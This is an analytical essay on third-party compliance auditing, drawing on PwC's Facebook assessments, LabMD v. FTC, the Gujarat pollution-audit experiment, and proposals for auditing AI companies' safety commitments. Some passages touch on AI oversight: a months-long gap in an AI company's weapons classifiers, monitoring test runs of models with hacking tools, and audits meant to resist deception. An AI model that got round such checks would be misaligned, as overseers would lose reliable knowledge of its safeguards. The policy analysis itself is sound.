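In March 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users from the developer of a personality quiz app. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reports that the app collected the data in 2014, when Facebook still allowed apps to do so, and that Facebook learned in late 2015 that the developer had sold it. The collection took place during PwC's previous assessment period, from February 2013 to February 2015, and Facebook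 learned of the sale during the period that PwC cleared in 2017.

In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described its privacy programme as nine "assertions" supported by 61 controls. The company itself had translated "reasonably designed" into these testable items, and PwC tested them.

An assessor using this method can easily issue a clean report despite a large leak. Suppose a control requires staff to check each app against Facebook's rules. If those rules let apps read data about their users' friends, the control can work perfectly while the data leaves. The order also required the assessor to explain how the controls met the "reasonably designed" standard. But an assessor who starts from the company's list of controls is more likely to ask whether each one works than which ones are missing.

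PwC also left out the companies that Facebook had bought and continued to run independently. In emails obtained by EPIC (2018), a privacy group, FTC staff complained that PwC's 2015 report did not show "whether and how Facebook addressed the impact of acquisitions", and they had similar concerns about the 2017 report. Yet the exclusion had some support in the order's text, because the definitions expressly include subsidiaries in the rules on deception, consent and deletion, but not in the sections on the privacy programme and its assessment.

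When the FTC asked for PwC to verify what the 2015 assessment had covered, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", and left Facebook to forward it. PwC added that its understanding was consistent with Facebook's own account. The FTC was depending on a firm that regarded Facebook as its client, though replying this way may have been ordinary professional courtesy.

In July 2019 the US government, acting for the FTC, filed a complaint in court alleging that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonably designed privacy programme, although PwC had certified that it had one. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court decided whether PwC or the FTC was right.

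Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) noted that the violations took place while PwC was evaluating Facebook, and warned that the incentives of paid private overseers "may not always be well aligned" with their task. It also cited internal documents showing that Facebook let apps collect excessive data if they spent enough on advertising. Whether PwC saw those documents isn't public. Chopra thought even the FTC, which can compel companies to produce documents, had only a limited view of what Facebook had done. A more independent assessor might therefore have missed the violations too, unless it had much better access.

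### A court's objection to "reasonable" security

In June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica news, a federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled on an FTC order with nearly the same wording as Facebook's. The case, *LabMD v. FTC*, concerned a cancer-testing laboratory where an employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file of personal details on about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information and to have outsiders assess it regularly.

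The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's lax security had been unlawful, but they still threw out the order. It required a complete overhaul of the company's security while containing, in the court's words, "precious little" about how to do it, and it did not tell LabMD to stop any particular practice.

The court explained the problem with an imaginary dispute in which the FTC later accuses LabMD of breaching the order because it lacks a particular safeguard. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme would include it, and LabMD's expert disagrees. Nothing in the order settles the question. A judge who sided with the FTC would be adding a requirement to the order after the fact and punishing LabMD for not having met it.

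Delaware judges have applied "commercially reasonable efforts" to companies such as Johnson & Johnson, so courts can work with open-ended wording. But the Auris contract let them measure Johnson & Johnson's efforts against those for its own priority devices, and the remedy was money for a past failure. An order backed by penalties for disobedience has to tell the company in advance what it must do.

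The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, where the state is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. But if the state wins and asks for an order that OpenAI "adequately" protect the public, OpenAI could make the same objection. The state would do better to ask for specific measures, such as monitoring every test run in which a model has access to hacking tools.

### The new order and the next assessor

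The replacement order took effect in April 2020. Facebook still chose its assessor, but the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) changed almost everything else about the assessor's job.

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the assessor | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with approval from a committee of independent directors and from the FTC |
| Removing the assessor | No rule | Needs a majority of that committee |
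| Evidence | Generally accepted professional procedures | The same, but no finding may rest mainly on management's word, and the assessor must explain why the evidence is sufficient |
| Task | Certify that the controls are effective | Assess how effective each part of the programme is and identify "any gaps or weaknesses" |
| Reports | Only the first goes to the FTC automatically | Every report goes to the FTC within ten days |
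| Companies covered | Facebook | Facebook and WhatsApp |

The assessor also has to give the FTC its working papers on request and can't refuse on grounds of confidentiality. It meets the directors' committee every quarter, partly without managers present.

The FTC also replaced the phrase "reasonably designed" in the clause on the privacy programme with several pages of specific requirements. Facebook must review each new product for privacy risks before launch. For the riskier ones, it must also write down which safeguards it knew about but didn't adopt, and why. This makes motivated reinterpretation harder, because the company has to record its reasons before anyone knows whether the product will cause trouble. Chopra objected that Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to collect "as long as it creates a paper trail".

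The next assessor was much more critical. According to Insurance Journal (2023), Facebook hired the consulting firm Protiviti, which reported "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme in July 2021. The FTC cited the assessor's findings in 2023 when it accused the company, by then called Meta, of not fully complying with the 2020 order. The agency also proposed barring Meta from making money from children's data. Meta called the proposal baseless and said it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading programme. The timeline in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) shows that in January 2025 the Commission was still issuing decisions about its authority to modify the order.

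Facebook picked both assessors, so better instructions can apparently make a difference even when the company chooses its own assessor. But one comparison can't show how much, because Protiviti is a different firm, was examining a larger programme, and knew that PwC's clean reports had become an embarrassment.

### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution audits in Gujarat provide evidence on how much the choice of auditor matters. Since 1996 the state has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the air and water. The factory hires and pays the auditor. On paper the system had strong safeguards. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

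The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

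- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this might happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

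Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. In the auditors' reports, 73% of the particle readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

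Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particle readings under the new system still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-measurements.

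The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at factories under the new system had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. This modest drop came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. It had the power to do so, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

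Each factory got the whole package or none of it, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-measurement, a factory could still bribe a better-paid auditor. Even with a college re-measuring, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business if factories chose their own auditors. Higher pay alone is a poor explanation, since they estimate that doing the work honestly added 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. They also caution that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

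### What carries over to "adequate" and "appropriate"

The Gujarat auditors judged whether a chimney's emissions exceeded a government limit. The colleges could measure the same chimney again to check the auditors' readings, and every other part of the system depended on that check. Nobody can re-measure whether an AI company's safeguards were "adequate". A second reviewer can give another opinion, but if auditors earn more for agreeing with it, they have a reason to guess that opinion and avoid unusual conclusions, even correct ones.

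The bias may also be of a different kind. Readings that cluster just below a legal limit look like deliberate fabrication, which the threat of exposure can deter, but motivated reinterpretation is often sincere. Loewenstein, one of the economists behind the bargaining experiments, argued with others that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and colleagues saw their trial as a test of whether changing auditors' incentives could overcome such ties. The new incentives did so for pollution readings, but they might not change the judgment of a reviewer who honestly believes that a company's safeguards are appropriate.

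Random assignment and pooled payment should carry over better because neither requires a right answer. An auditor whom the company can't choose or dismiss has less reason to adopt the company's reading of a vague word. The Brennan Center's idea of a common fund for auditing election pledges would achieve part of this.

Some evidence from finance, where judgment matters more than it does in measuring chimney emissions, supports this. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

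Many safety promises also have parts that an auditor can recheck, for example by rerunning a benchmark, attacking a filter without warning, or looking up whether a monitoring system was on during a given week. Anthropic's weapons classifiers had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, and a surprise test of a random sample of traffic might have found it much sooner. If auditors checked these facts as they did in Gujarat, arguments over what counts as "adequate" would at least start from an agreed record.

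The small size of the AI audit market is a harder problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and hundreds of factories needed them. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and they would have only a few companies to audit. Random assignment among two or three candidates achieves little, and an auditor with so few possible clients has reason to avoid offending any of them, even if its fee comes from a pool.

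### Three levels of compliance review

The most detailed proposal for AI companies, by Homewood and colleagues, does not go nearly as far as the Gujarat system. It sets out three levels of ambition for voluntary reviews in which the company hires the reviewer.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) | A Big Four firm and a firm that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
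| Evidence | High-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations, test results and the models themselves |
| Method | Grade the framework's text as it stands | Translate it into a short list of controls | Translate it into a detailed list of controls |
| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
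| If the company fails | No delay | Delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delays certain actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

They think a leading company could reach the first two levels in its first review. PwC cleared Facebook even though its review was stronger than the minimalist level in some ways. The review tested specific controls on a fixed schedule, and a regulator could ask for the reports.

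The accountants know how to run a compliance review but know little about advanced AI, so it makes sense to combine them with the testing firms, which understand AI but lack compliance experience. METR, for example, had no experience with compliance reviews when the paper came out in 2025, though it has since reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews have serious drawbacks. Reviewers might leak secrets or be hacked, and an insider from Amazon's cloud business once used a weakness found during a security compliance review to get at customer data from the bank Capital One. Reviews also take up senior staff's time, which is hardest on small companies. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the launch. The company's lawyers may not want a written record of known problems, since it could later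 help someone prove negligence.

Companies can reduce most of these risks by tracking which files reviewers open, keeping the most sensitive material on site, and protecting employees who speak up.

The conflict of interest is harder to remove. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that auditors' desire to keep large clients can make their reviews too favourable, but argue that auditors also have a reason to protect their reputations because companies usually seek reputable ones. In Gujarat, however, factories had reason to value a reputation for leniency, and PwC's good reputation did not prevent the trouble at Facebook. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that a company avoid reviewers who sell it other services. That would help, but the company would still be paying for the review itself.

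The paper's proposal for how companies would respond to reviews has another weakness. One option is to delay actions until the company complies in key areas, which the company sensibly has to define beforehand. But the company could also decide where it has fallen short by choosing which findings it agrees with, which would return the final judgment to the company after an unwelcome review.

The paper recommends translating each vague commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. Its example is a promise to keep a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe) accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. A reviewer could mark every one of these "yes" while the safety case was badly wrong. Facebook's 61 controls had the same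 limitation. Controls are still worth having, because a reviewer can establish very little without them, but they test whether a company was diligent much better than whether its work was adequate.

For commitments whose wording is hardest to interpret, the paper suggests another option that seems more honest. A reviewer could report that it can't determine whether the company complied, and list the commitments that need a clearer definition. A company that received such a list every year would find it harder to present vague wording as flexibility.

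Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-wrote the paper, later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants independent audits of the leading AI companies to become standard. AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited access up to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Homewood and colleagues mostly assume that the company cooperates, so they largely leave aside the deception that the highest level is meant to handle. The highest level would also require far more access than any AI company is known to have given an outsider. Gallagher describes AVERI as just beginning to build the infrastructure for verification.

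### Who should write the standard

Better auditors would not help much if the company could write a framework that it was certain to pass. Gallagher makes this objection about Anthropic's legal compliance framework, and the Facebook case supports it, since PwC was checking controls that Facebook had drawn up. The problem didn't arise in Gujarat because no factory set its own pollution limit.

Her answer is the American accounting model, in which a private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Auditors then work from rules that their client did not write. The board's staff can also revise a rule when practice changes, which addresses the worry that AI moves too fast for legislation.

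Separate standard-setters also have weaknesses. In the 1990s the accounting board proposed requiring companies to count employee stock options as an expense. Technology companies objected, the Senate passed a resolution against it, and the board retreated for about a decade. An AI standards body would face companies with at least as much influence, and would have to recruit many of its experts from them.

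Accounting also shows that a good standard doesn't make the auditor independent. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and fine the auditors of public companies. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported a rule that would have required companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentive this creates.

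Gallagher also mentions Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as an upper limit on some risk, and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Competition might produce better tests than a single board. But if AI companies could choose among the licensed bodies, they would have the same reason as Gujarat's factories to prefer the most lenient.

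The proposal relies on the government to withdraw licences from bodies that go easy on their clients. Gujarat's regulator already had that power over its auditors under the old system, yet nearly a third of their readings were false. The reports improved when the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them from a pool, and independent colleges re-measured some of their readings. A government that licensed private AI regulators would likewise need independent technical staff to check their work, and outcomes defined precisely enough for those staff to measure.
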